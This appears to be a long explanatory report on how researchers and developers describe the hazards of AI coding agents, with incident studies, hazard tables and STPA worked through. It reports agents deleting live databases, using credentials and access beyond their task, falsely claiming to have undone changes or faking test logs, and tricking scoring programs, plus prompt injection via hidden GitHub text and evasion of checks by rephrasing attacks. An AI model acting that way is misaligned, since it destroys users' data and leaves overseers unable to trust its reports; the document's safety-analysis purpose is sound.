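More is known about peer reviewers than about any other readers. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 generally had to read the whole paper to judge whether authors had thought properly about harm, because the section references in the authors' checklists were not enough. A computer security reviewer interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) doubted that anyone could tell from a paper whether the research was done ethically, and said reviewers could tell only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up".

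The benefits of hazard descriptions for developers are mostly unproven. In the guide to their REAL ML worksheet, Smith and colleagues list preventing inappropriate applications as one benefit of describing limitations clearly, but they did not test this on readers. The RiskRAG experiments did test readers, with encouraging results, but the researchers gave them the risk report directly, whereas a developer who downloads an agent's code may never open the paper. Liu and colleagues add that technical jargon may make impact statements hard for people outside the subfield to understand.

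Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could have developers install a coding agent, give half of them a vague hazard statement and the rest a specific one, and count how many in each group restrict the agent's password.

There is even less evidence about regulators. In one Stanford project, researchers planned a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while filling in the review form that others could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. They consulted federal policymakers and people in industry, but concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Officials heard about this hazard directly from the researchers, before a statement was published.

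## What papers and developers say about the hazards of coding agents

Researchers who build a coding agent know what people will use it for, unlike the inventors of a general method. The agent can also do damage directly, because it can run a bad command itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest one for a person to run.

### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which developers call a scaffold or harness. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. This usually lets the model read and edit files, download software and use a shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. Some agents can also rent servers from a cloud provider.

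The scaffold has the same permissions as the person who started it, unless somebody restricts it. *AgentBay* (2025), a paper on isolating agents, gives the example of an agent whose code contains `rm -fr /`, a command to delete every file the user has permission to delete. A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted code, limits which files such a command can delete.

A coding agent that has passwords and digital keys can affect systems beyond the computer it runs on. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists leaked keys and unauthorized changes to code repositories among the possible failures. It recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

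Developers often keep credentials in ordinary text files, where an agent can find them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case that involved no attacker and no unusual request. A user asked an agent to investigate an authorization error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a web request, and they ended up in an outside service's logs.

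Many agents save notes, procedures or new tools for future tasks, which can also affect their later behaviour. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) that saved information can become unsafe without ever having been malicious. A remark may be harmless within one conversation, unsafe as a permanent memory and worse once the agent has turned it into a rule for every task. Even ordinary project notes can mislead an agent. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes and proposed deleting a working login system.

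The hazard therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as on the model. In a container with no passwords and no network connection, a model can still write bad code, but it can't empty a live database. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 failures to the model and the other six to the scaffold. They call the result preliminary, and 15 cases are too few to settle the proportion, but both the model and the scaffold clearly matter.

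This makes a hazard statement harder to write, because the person who installs an agent often decides what it may do. Authors can still describe the default permissions and what happens if a user widens them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, summarizes a study of dozens of papers and deployed systems. The study found that academic papers hardly deal with the controls companies use, such as limited permissions and requests for approval while the agent works. Users of those controls end up either tired of approving requests or with an unsupervised agent.

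### The nearest thing to a count

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of hazard statements in coding-agent papers. The closest is *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on agents that carry out cyberattacks so that security teams can test their defences. One researcher and two language models each labelled all the papers, and the two researchers then settled the disagreements.

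| What the authors report | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| A measure that protects the experiment, such as a sandbox | 91% |
| That somebody could misuse the agent | 57% |
| A concrete example of misuse or its impact | 35% |
| Advice for defenders, mostly general | 31% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |

Happe and Cito conclude that the safeguards commonly protect the experiment rather than the public. The 15% figure depends on a strict definition that excludes papers giving only general advice on securing a computer, but other findings also support their conclusion. Half of the papers released either the code or the attack prompts, and only 7% explicitly withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. Nine papers described getting around a language model's safety filters, and none reported telling the model's provider.

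The figures on misuse may not apply to agents that fix bugs, whose hazards are mostly accidents. The 91% figure probably does apply, because anyone who runs untrusted code thousands of times has a selfish reason to contain it.

Security conferences have also begun to require more of authors than machine learning conferences do. According to Happe and Cito, USENIX Security's 2026 rules require authors to list their safeguards or, if they offer none, the risks they left unmitigated.

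### Six statements, scored

The six papers below illustrate how authors describe these hazards, but they don't represent the literature. Four are from 2024 and two from 2026:

- *SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, presents an agent that fixes reported bugs in software projects.
- *OpenHands* (2024), from a project that Xingyao Wang led, presents an open platform for building agents.
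- *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presents an environment for training them.
- Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, studied systems that build up libraries of small programs or proofs to solve mathematics problems. These are simpler than coding agents, but some of them run the code they write.
- *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark of harmful actions by coding agents.
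- *AIM* (2026) presents a research agent that writes and runs code.

The 2024 papers describe agents far less capable than today's, but the papers are still useful for checking what authors foresaw before agents could access millions of lines of real code. Each score covers only the best-described hazard in a paper's ethics, impact or limitations section.

| Field | *SWE-agent* | *OpenHands* | *SWE-Gym* | Berlot-Attwell and colleagues | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | *AIM* |
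|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Who is affected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In *SWE-agent*, Yang and colleagues warn that running generated code on a personal computer could accidentally delete files, and they print a command that would do it. They ran their own agent in Docker containers, a common type of sandbox. They concede that containers are less secure than virtual machines, but consider them secure enough for code that isn't designed to break out. Sections on risk rarely explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, as this one does. A generous reader might give the paper a fifth point for identifying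 who would be harmed, since that is obviously the computer's owner.

The paper's second hazard is just as concrete. Someone could publish a fake copy of the test data in which a bug report tells the agent to write a program that records keystrokes and hide it in a folder. The safeguard is weaker, because it consists of telling people which websites are official. The third hazard is that people could use such agents to produce malicious code. For this, the paper offers only the hope that an open release will help others work out suitable restrictions.

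The ethics statement in *OpenHands* is much vaguer. *OpenHands* says that agents could pose "security risks to society" but gives no example. The statement gets a point because the platform is designed so that people can supervise the agent. Oddly, it mentions neither the platform's Docker sandbox nor the automatic tests that covered it, so a lack of safeguards can't explain the low score.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues earn two points in about 15 words by noting that executing generated code is a security risk and that they sandboxed one of their systems. The *SWE-Gym* statement is several times longer and covers jobs, licensing and malicious code, but it leaves safeguards to future work, as many NeurIPS authors did in 2021.

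*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* names hazards that include corrupted code and disrupted computing environments. Its safeguard restricts the tools an agent may use for each type of task. The paper reports that the safeguard was effective on the three types tested, and says that longer, open-ended work will probably need a different design. Reporting one failure rate from its benchmark would have earned the paper the likelihood point.

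In *AIM*, the hazard is that an agent tricks the program that scores its solutions. The researchers used scoring programs that the agent could not change, and had a separate auditor look for cheating. The paper also says that a person should review the results before anyone applies such a system to consequential work. It does not say what happens to somebody who relies on a solution that only seemed to pass.

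Five of the six papers describe a safeguard, a far higher share than among the 2021 NeurIPS statements. Six papers are too few to establish a trend, but the difference fits the audit of attack agents, since people who need a container anyway can report it as a safeguard.

No author estimates how likely the harm is, how severe it would be or who would suffer it. These are the details a user most needs when deciding whether to let an agent into a live system. Authors can often state severity without running any trials, and here "The deleted files are gone unless you have a backup" would have been enough.

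Short checklist answers tend to be vaguer than any of these statements. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a paper on repairing programs that solve abstract puzzles, answers "yes" to the NeurIPS question on impacts and says its impact statement covers "dual-use risks associated with stronger code-generation and reasoning systems". This is fine as a pointer to the impact statement, but it would score zero as a description of a hazard and would fit nearly every paper on code generation.

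### What developers publish about their products

Most people use agents that companies sell, and those companies have no conference rule to follow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, be able to handle general tasks with little supervision, and have either a large following or a prominent developer. The index includes Claude Code and OpenAI Codex because they can do general work through code, but excludes tools that only assist with programming, such as GitHub Copilot.

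The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, using only public sources and replies from the developers. Eight of the 45 concern safety, evaluation and impact, including guardrails, sandboxing, safety tests and testing by outsiders. (These eight have nothing to do with the eight fields of the specificity score.)

The index lists no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of its 1,110 entries on other subjects (about 8%).

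Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. These platforms often leave customers to set up the guardrails.

Filled entries aren't necessarily specific, and across the whole index they average 14 words. "Runs in a sandbox" is a real disclosure, but it doesn't specify which files and passwords are in the sandbox with the agent.

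An earlier index covered the end of 2024. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, documented 67 systems, about three quarters of which specialized in software engineering or in operating a computer. Some of the results of the two indexes look comparable:

| Public information on | End of 2024 (67 systems) | End of 2025 (30 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| A safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
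| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The first index included 18 academic projects. The second was much more selective and favoured large companies, which are more likely to have a safety policy and a testing team, so the middle row is not evidence of a doubling. The number of systems with published results from internal safety tests was five in both years.

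Both groups of researchers contrast what developers publish about safety with what they publish about capabilities. The gap is clear in the first index, where 70% of the systems had public documentation and 49% had public code. It is narrower in the second index than the researchers' wording suggests. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five, so most of the developers published neither. The share of empty entries is better evidence than this comparison that developers disclose less about safety.

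The indexes also miss anything that developers keep private. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections, so some companies may have run unpublished tests, though these would do little to help users choose an agent.

### A system card beside a paper's statement

A company's most detailed disclosure is usually a system card, a published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a released AI system. Only four of the 30 agents had a card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others had at most a card for the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers, because the agent's tools and level of autonomy change what can go wrong.

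OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and a terminal, covers compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), hallucinations, fairness, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy, according to Staufer and colleagues. OpenAI tested these with established benchmarks. The results give at least a partial indication of how likely the hazards are, whereas the statement in *SWE-agent* includes nothing about likelihood.

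But most of the subjects on that list concern what a person might get the system to say or help with. Yang and colleagues describe something that could happen to a careful user in ordinary use, though they report no measurements. A shop that wants to know whether an agent will delete its orders needs someone to measure that type of hazard, as the company measured the ones on its list.

OpenAI also documents safeguards against accidents. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as making a payment, and it works on a virtual computer with limited network access. This describes the safeguards well, but it would be more useful if it included how often the agent failed to ask for approval.

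### What has gone wrong

Al Hasan and Biswas compared the failures that users report with those that researchers study. They collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools, filtered them with language models, and confirmed by hand that 547 described a safety failure during ordinary use. One incident could involve several kinds of failure. They also searched 22 conferences and journals from 2020 to 2025, followed citations, and found 185 relevant papers.

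| Kind of failure | Incidents, out of 547 | Papers, out of 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 2 |
| Destroying data, code or files | 134 | 0 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Reporting work that the agent had not done | 86 | 0 |
| Leaking passwords or other secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Violating copyright | 1 | 10 |

The two columns differ sharply, but they don't measure the same thing, as the researchers acknowledge. People rarely open a support ticket about copyright, for example. The zeros also make the gap look slightly larger than it is. Yang and colleagues had mentioned accidental deletion in 2024, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, who used a simulated environment to safely find dangerous uses of tools. Researchers evidently knew that agents could destroy things, but they had mentioned it in passing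 more than they had studied it.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. A critical incident causes immediate, irreversible harm, such as the loss of thousands of lines of code, while a high-severity incident is serious but recoverable. Users lost data in 170 incidents and money in 48. Since people are much more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance, the 60% figure surely overstates the share of failures that are this severe.

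The study can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also account for much of what people ask agents to do. The researchers acknowledge this in their discussion of limits, though elsewhere they write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their data are consistent with that claim but don't establish it. An author filling in a hazard statement could take the effects and severity from this study but would still have to measure likelihood.

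### Which fields would have named the event

The table roughly compares four cases from Al Hasan and Biswas with the four statements from 2024. The products in these cases differ from the systems in the papers, so the middle column shows only whether any of the authors had described that kind of event. The right-hand column lists the fields that would have been most useful to the person who suffered the loss.

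| What happened | In a 2024 statement? | Most useful fields |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session | Yes, as accidental deletion | Severity, safeguard |
| Replit's agent deleted a live database when nobody was supposed to change anything | Only as deletion in general | Source |
| An agent changed a settings file against instructions, then reported that it had undone the change | No | Trigger, check |
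| An agent rented a large database for a tiny data set, and the user got a $2,400 bill | No | Severity, check |

In the first case, the user reported that 23 days of work had been compromised. A statement like the one in *SWE-agent* would have warned this user that deletion was possible. The paper's safeguard, a container, would have helped only if the agent had been working on a copy. When developers put an agent to work in the real project folder, it can destroy the code it is supposed to improve, even inside a container. "Save a version before each session" is a better safeguard against this hazard.

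The Replit case resembles the invented shop with the live database. Predicting the trigger would have been hard, because an agent can arrive at a bad command in so many ways, but the source is much easier to state. A customer who reads "the agent can write to your live database" can remove that access without knowing what might go wrong. The source may therefore be the most useful field for coding agents, and three of the six papers left it empty.

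In the third case, a developer told an agent only to add new code. The agent edited an existing configuration file, after which the system would not start, and then wrongly reported that it had restored the file. It also added a software library that didn't work in the live environment, which forced an emergency rollback. Useful advice to the developer would have been to compare the files before and after rather than rely on the agent's own report.

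Such false reports are common in the data. Besides the 86 incidents in the table, the researchers counted 53 in which an agent faked evidence, such as a test log, and 50 in which it presented unsafe or untested work as sound. They use words like "deception" to describe the output and make no claim about intent. They recommend that tools tie every claim of success to a record of what the agent did. At the end of 2025, ten of the 30 agents in the newer index showed users a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

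In the last case, the data set was 35 megabytes, small enough for almost any computer. The database cost $375 a month, and the developer noticed only after six months. None of the 2024 statements mentions money, but one sentence could cover both the severity of this hazard and a way to catch it: "The agent can rent servers that cost hundreds of dollars a month, so set a spending alert."

Picking the right field is easier once the damage is known, and a statement that listed every conceivable accident would have included these four without being useful. The fairer test is whether an author could have filled in the field beforehand with reasonable effort. An author could probably have done so for the live database and the cloud bill, since a developer knows which services an agent can reach. The false report would have been harder to anticipate, because somebody would have had to run the agent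 on tasks it couldn't complete and read what it wrote afterwards.

Some incidents don't fit in a single row. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published an investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI, Hugging Face and several AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites the investigation, which covers, among other things, how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Chen and colleagues use the incident to argue for tracing a failure from step to step, because the incident's extent depended on how information took on new roles as it moved between parts of the system. A hazard statement with one source, one trigger and one effect can describe a deleted folder, but an incident like this one would need several entries and some way of showing how one leads to the next.

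## How a hazard table is built, worked through for a coding agent

A hazard table has one row per hazard and one column per field, so an author who never estimated the likelihood leaves an empty cell that any reader can see. Engineers normally draw one up for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, adapted the technique to Codex, a language model from OpenAI that completed a programmer's code. (OpenAI now sells a coding agent under the same name. The 2022 model only made suggestions, for instance inside GitHub Copilot.)

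### From capabilities to a decision

A risk assessment usually assumes that engineers know what the system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues measured its capabilities first. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It worked best on problems that fit into one function, and it failed at programs that run several processes at once.

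They then listed where hazards could come from: the applications people build, misalignment (the model doing something other than what the user intends), the product's design, the law, defence and security, and effects on the economy and the environment. For each hazard, they described the trigger and the effect.

Next they rated each hazard twice. Severity runs from 1 to 4, and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), with the letters taken from a US military safety standard. The capability tests informed the letters, since there was no record of accidents to count. Together the two ratings give the Hazard Risk Index, and each of its 20 cells has a decision attached:

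| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2 Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3 Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
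| 4 Minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company stops operations and fixes the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means senior management decides whether to accept the risk, and "review" means management reviews it.

The last steps are to add safeguards, rate the hazard again and name a way to verify that the safeguards work. The aim is to get the residual risk as low as reasonably practicable, which involves weighing each safeguard's benefit against its cost.

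### The published row on buggy code

Khlaaf and colleagues published three simplified sample rows. One concerns a programmer whose code already has a mistake in it:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Alignment |
| Hazard | Codex writes code with bugs when the code it starts from has bugs |
| Trigger | A programmer using Copilot enters code with a bug, and Copilot adds further defects |
| Effect | Vulnerable code compromises the security and privacy of people who use the finished program |
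| Index before safeguards | 2B, unacceptable |
| Safeguards | Tools that scan code for flaws, training against malicious suggestions, documentation of the model's limits |
| Index after safeguards | 2C, undesirable |
| Check | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and evaluation by people |

An author could put most of this into a paragraph: "Codex may add to the bugs in a user's code. We address this with security scanning, training and documentation, and we check the results by red teaming." That would be better than nearly any statement in the NeurIPS samples, but it would give readers the impression that the problem is under control.

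The two ratings contradict that impression. Without safeguards, the hazard was bad enough to stop operations, and even with all of them in place, it still needed a senior manager's decision. The severity stayed at 2, presumably because a scanner makes vulnerable code rarer but doesn't reduce the harm from the code it misses.

The safeguards improve the index by only one letter, from B to C, but that moves the hazard out of the unacceptable range. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that it is an open question how far each safeguard lowers the index. The most important step is therefore a guess, though a sceptical reader can see where it is made.

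Another sample row, on people who use Codex to help build weapons or other safety-critical systems, seems to contain a mistake. Its rating goes from 1E to 3E, a lower severity, after limits on how much code a user can request. Such limits might slow somebody down, but they wouldn't make the finished weapon less deadly. The decision is the same for both ratings.

The published table has no column for who is affected, lists checks without defining a passing result, and doesn't record who accepted the 2C risk or why.

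### Measurements for two new rows

The hazard table for a coding agent with shell access needs different rows. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test set of harms elicited from coding agents, is a useful starting point for listing them. In 58% of its cases the agent touched something outside its task, in 51% it deleted or wiped data, and in 23% it loosened permissions. One agent opened its files to every user of the computer so that teammates could easily access them. These percentages depend on how the researchers chose the cases, so they help with listing hazards but not with estimating their likelihood.

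Better numbers exist for the deletion of live data. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models in them. Each rebuild had a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause. In their version of the Replit incident, a user asks for a bug fix, and the project's tests recreate a table in the live database. An agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 records. Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

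*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure, how often agents go beyond a harmless request, for example by deleting the only copy of a password file during a clean-up. Across about 7,500 runs of four products, the rate was 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. These rates also count runs in which the agent only read sensitive files.

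The likelihood that a coding agent carries out a malicious instruction in a repository (a project's collection of code and documents) is the chance that the instruction is present multiplied by the chance that the agent follows it if it is. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for text that the website hides from people but passes on to agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, and another four in two million README files. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

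The average understates the risk to famous projects, because attackers prefer them. Google's Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks, and its item numbers rose by about 7,300 between the first and the last. That is roughly one attack per 2,000 items, or one successful attack per 10,000 at a 19% success rate. The same calculation for an average GitHub item gives one in 17 million.

### The two rows, filled in

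Khlaaf and colleagues don't give the numerical cut-offs for their letters, so the ones here are invented. A means more than one task in 10, B more than one in 100, C more than one in 1,000, D more than one in a million, and E anything rarer. All the ratings are illustrative. The table is turned sideways, with one column per hazard.

| Field | Deletion of live data | Hidden instruction in a repository |
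|---|---|---|
| Setting | The shop's tests use its live database | The agent handles strangers' bug reports for a popular public project |
| Source | The agent's password opens the live database | The agent reads hidden text and can reach the project's secret keys |
| Trigger | The agent runs the tests to check a bug fix | A stranger files a report containing a hidden command |
| Effect | The tests wipe the orders | The agent sends a key to the attacker |
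| Who is affected | Customers with unfilled orders | People who install the project's software |
| Severity | 2: many customers lose what they paid for | 2: the attacker can tamper with software that many people use |
| Likelihood | A: about half of sessions, from Wang, Alam and colleagues | D: about one report in 10,000, from Nakibly and Babo |
| Decision before safeguards | 2A, unacceptable | 2D, undesirable |
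| Safeguards | A separate test database, a password that opens nothing else, hourly backups | A filter that strips hidden text, no keys within the agent's reach, a person who reviews every change |
| Decision after safeguards | 3C, undesirable | 3D, acceptable with review |
| Check | Try the password on the live database; run the bug fix 35 times; restore a backup every month | Replay the published attacks on each new model; plant a fake key and watch for its use |

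The hourly backup lowers the severity of a deletion from 2 to 3, since the shop would lose at most an hour of orders. The C is harder to defend. The 15 clean control sessions are a direct test of the separate database, but 15 is a small number. After $n$ trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

at the usual 95% level of confidence, which is 20% for 15 trials. The shop would need about 380 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in 100. Even the 200 clean runs in the shop's earlier table would support only a B.

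The case for a C therefore depends on the password, which blocks the command even if the model tries to run it. The agent could still find another password on the same computer, as one agent did in a case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, and nobody has measured how often that happens. But 3B and 3C lead to the same decision, so the shop only has to rule out an A, and 35 clean runs are enough for that.

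Of the safeguards in the second column, the filter has the best published evidence. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, none of the five models carried out any of the 43 attacks. But the filter works only on hidden text. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested checks of this general kind, such as lists of permitted actions, and harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions. When they rephrased or rerouted the attack to get around the check, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions, though these covered fewer of the incidents. The rating of 3D therefore relies more on keeping the keys away from the agent, which limits the damage if an attack gets through.

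The D may also be too low. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a malicious script in the test or configuration files of 20 real projects. When they asked a coding agent to run the tests, the script stole a secret 45.5% of the time. Nobody seems to know how many public repositories contain such a script.

### Safeguards that are only words

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence that tells the agent to be careful. In the re-rating step, an author has to decide how much that sentence reduces the risk, and the published results on this are mixed.

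Zhu and colleagues added security rules to the agent's instructions. The agent then warned its users more often, but the number of successful attacks didn't clearly fall, often because the warning came after the script had run. Wang, Alam and colleagues restated the rule in the user's message, and harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. They had chosen the test incidents because the models usually repeated them. But Qu and colleagues found that a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch cut Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 17.1% to zero.

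The most likely explanation is that a rule works when the agent can tell that it applies. An agent can easily recognise a password file outside the permitted list, but not a test suite that wipes the live database. Wang, Alam and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions and found none in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before acting. It helped to add a note after each command's output that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. Harm fell to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but remained as high as 62% for other models. An instruction such as "never change live data" therefore shouldn't change a hazard's rating much, but a specific warning might.

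Asking the user for approval did better still, with no harm in 135 sessions. But one model finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when it had to ask, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard. The user was simulated and approved only what the task required. Real users who get tired of the requests will be less reliable.

### Where the ratings go wrong

For Codex, the probabilities were informed guesses. Some hazards of coding agents have now been measured, but the results vary so much with the circumstances that a single probability letter can mislead. Zhu and colleagues' script succeeded 45.5% of the time when they asked the agent to run tests, but only 8.6% of the time when they asked it to fix a bug. Wang, Alam and colleagues calculate that differences between the rebuilt incidents explain 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explain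 only 2%.

A developer who publishes one letter for "deletion of data" therefore averages over customers who have little in common. Publishing a letter for a stated setting, as in the two rows above, is more honest, but customers must then check which setting is theirs.

Careful measurements of the same incident can disagree too. A second AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their written records without seeing the first versions, and the two sets agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred. The deletion row has a similar weakness. When Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent were tested as finished products in the rebuilt Replit incident, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three sessions each. That might justify a better letter than A for those two products, but six sessions without a deletion are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40%.

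The severity scale has a different problem, because its categories are built around injury and a wiped database could fit any of them. Category 1 covers death and permanent total disability, but also "system loss" and "direct harm", which is defined to include damage to property. Category 2 includes a serious error that affects many people, category 3 one that affects a few, and category 4 one with no lasting harm. At a likelihood of C, the deletion would be unacceptable in category 1, undesirable in 2 or 3, and acceptable without review in 4.

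For coding agents, it would make more sense to rate severity by how much is lost and whether it can be recovered. Al Hasan and Biswas did roughly this when they separated irreversible damage from serious but recoverable damage. The shop's entry in the earlier table, "up to an hour of orders, gone for good", is more useful to a customer than any of the four numbers.

Ratings also go out of date. The row on weapons got an E because Codex couldn't write code beyond narrow, tightly specified problems. Agents now carry out whole changes to a software project, so that reason no longer holds, and a C in the same row would make the hazard unacceptable. Other ratings have become too pessimistic. When Wang, Alam and colleagues reran eight published attacks after adding missing details, five still worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, but no more than four worked on any one of five newer models.

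Each rating should therefore include the model's name and a date. Wang, Alam and colleagues report that rerunning the whole set of incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so expense is not a good reason to keep an old rating.

### When every part works as designed

Some accidents have no faulty component to list in the source column. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague an explanation that mentions the appointment. The calendar tool read the entry correctly and the email tool delivered the message, so a table with one row for each tool could rate both as harmless.

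The hacking incident at Hugging Face, which involved many agents at once, had a similar element. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated its first step with 70 agents, 35 of which couldn't finish their task because a key had gone to the wrong agent. The configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had told the agents to use, and 11 of the 35 posted requests for help there. When the file listed a read-only copy instead, none of the 70 posted anything.

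System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for accidents of this sort. Older methods such as failure mode and effects analysis take a system apart and ask how each component could fail. STPA examines the commands that pass between the parts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

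1. List the losses that the people involved want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers (people, programs or agents), the commands they give and the feedback they get.
3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In the third stage, the analyst considers four possibilities for every command. Suppose the shop's scheduler sends the backup program an hourly command to copy the database, and each new copy replaces the last. The analyst wants to avoid losing the customers' orders, and the dangerous state is when the orders are missing from both the database and the backup.

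| How the command "back up now" could be unsafe | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent has locked the database for a long job, so the scheduler skips the hour |
| Giving it causes the hazard | The copy of an emptied database replaces the last good backup |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The backup runs just after the agent's clean-up instead of just before |
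| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent restarts the server halfway through, and half a copy replaces a whole one |

The second line undermines the deletion row above, where the backup justified a lower severity. No part of the system malfunctioned in this case, since the agent ran the tests, the scheduler kept to its timetable, and the backup program copied what was there. The analysis leads to two requirements that the row lacked. The shop should keep several old backups where the agent can't reach them and make a fresh one before each session. The danger is realistic, as Qu and colleagues mention an agent that erased a company's live database together with the backup stored beside it.

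In a pilot of STPA at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The effort was worthwhile for Google, but few research groups could spend that much time on one paper. Language models may take over some of the repetitive work, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) then applied STPA to a tool of that kind and found new hazards, such as a safety report being emailed before its errors are resolved.

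The four stages of STPA produce requirements but no probabilities, so an author would still need the ratings to decide which requirement to meet first. The two methods work reasonably well together because an author can use STPA to find the hazards and then give each one a row in the table.

### Methods made for agents

Doshi and colleagues shorten STPA for agents and add a step that turns its results into rules a program can enforce. They start by listing everybody the agent affects and what each of them values. In their example, a calendar's owner values privacy, so the matching loss is a leak of private details. The agent could cause that loss by emailing those details, so the requirement is that its emails contain only what the recipient may know. In the final rule, every piece of data carries a label, and a separate program that the agent cannot override blocks any email that would send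 private data to the wrong person.

Without the rules, an automatic search of a mathematical model of the system quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among the sequences it covered. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which somebody has to supply for every tool.

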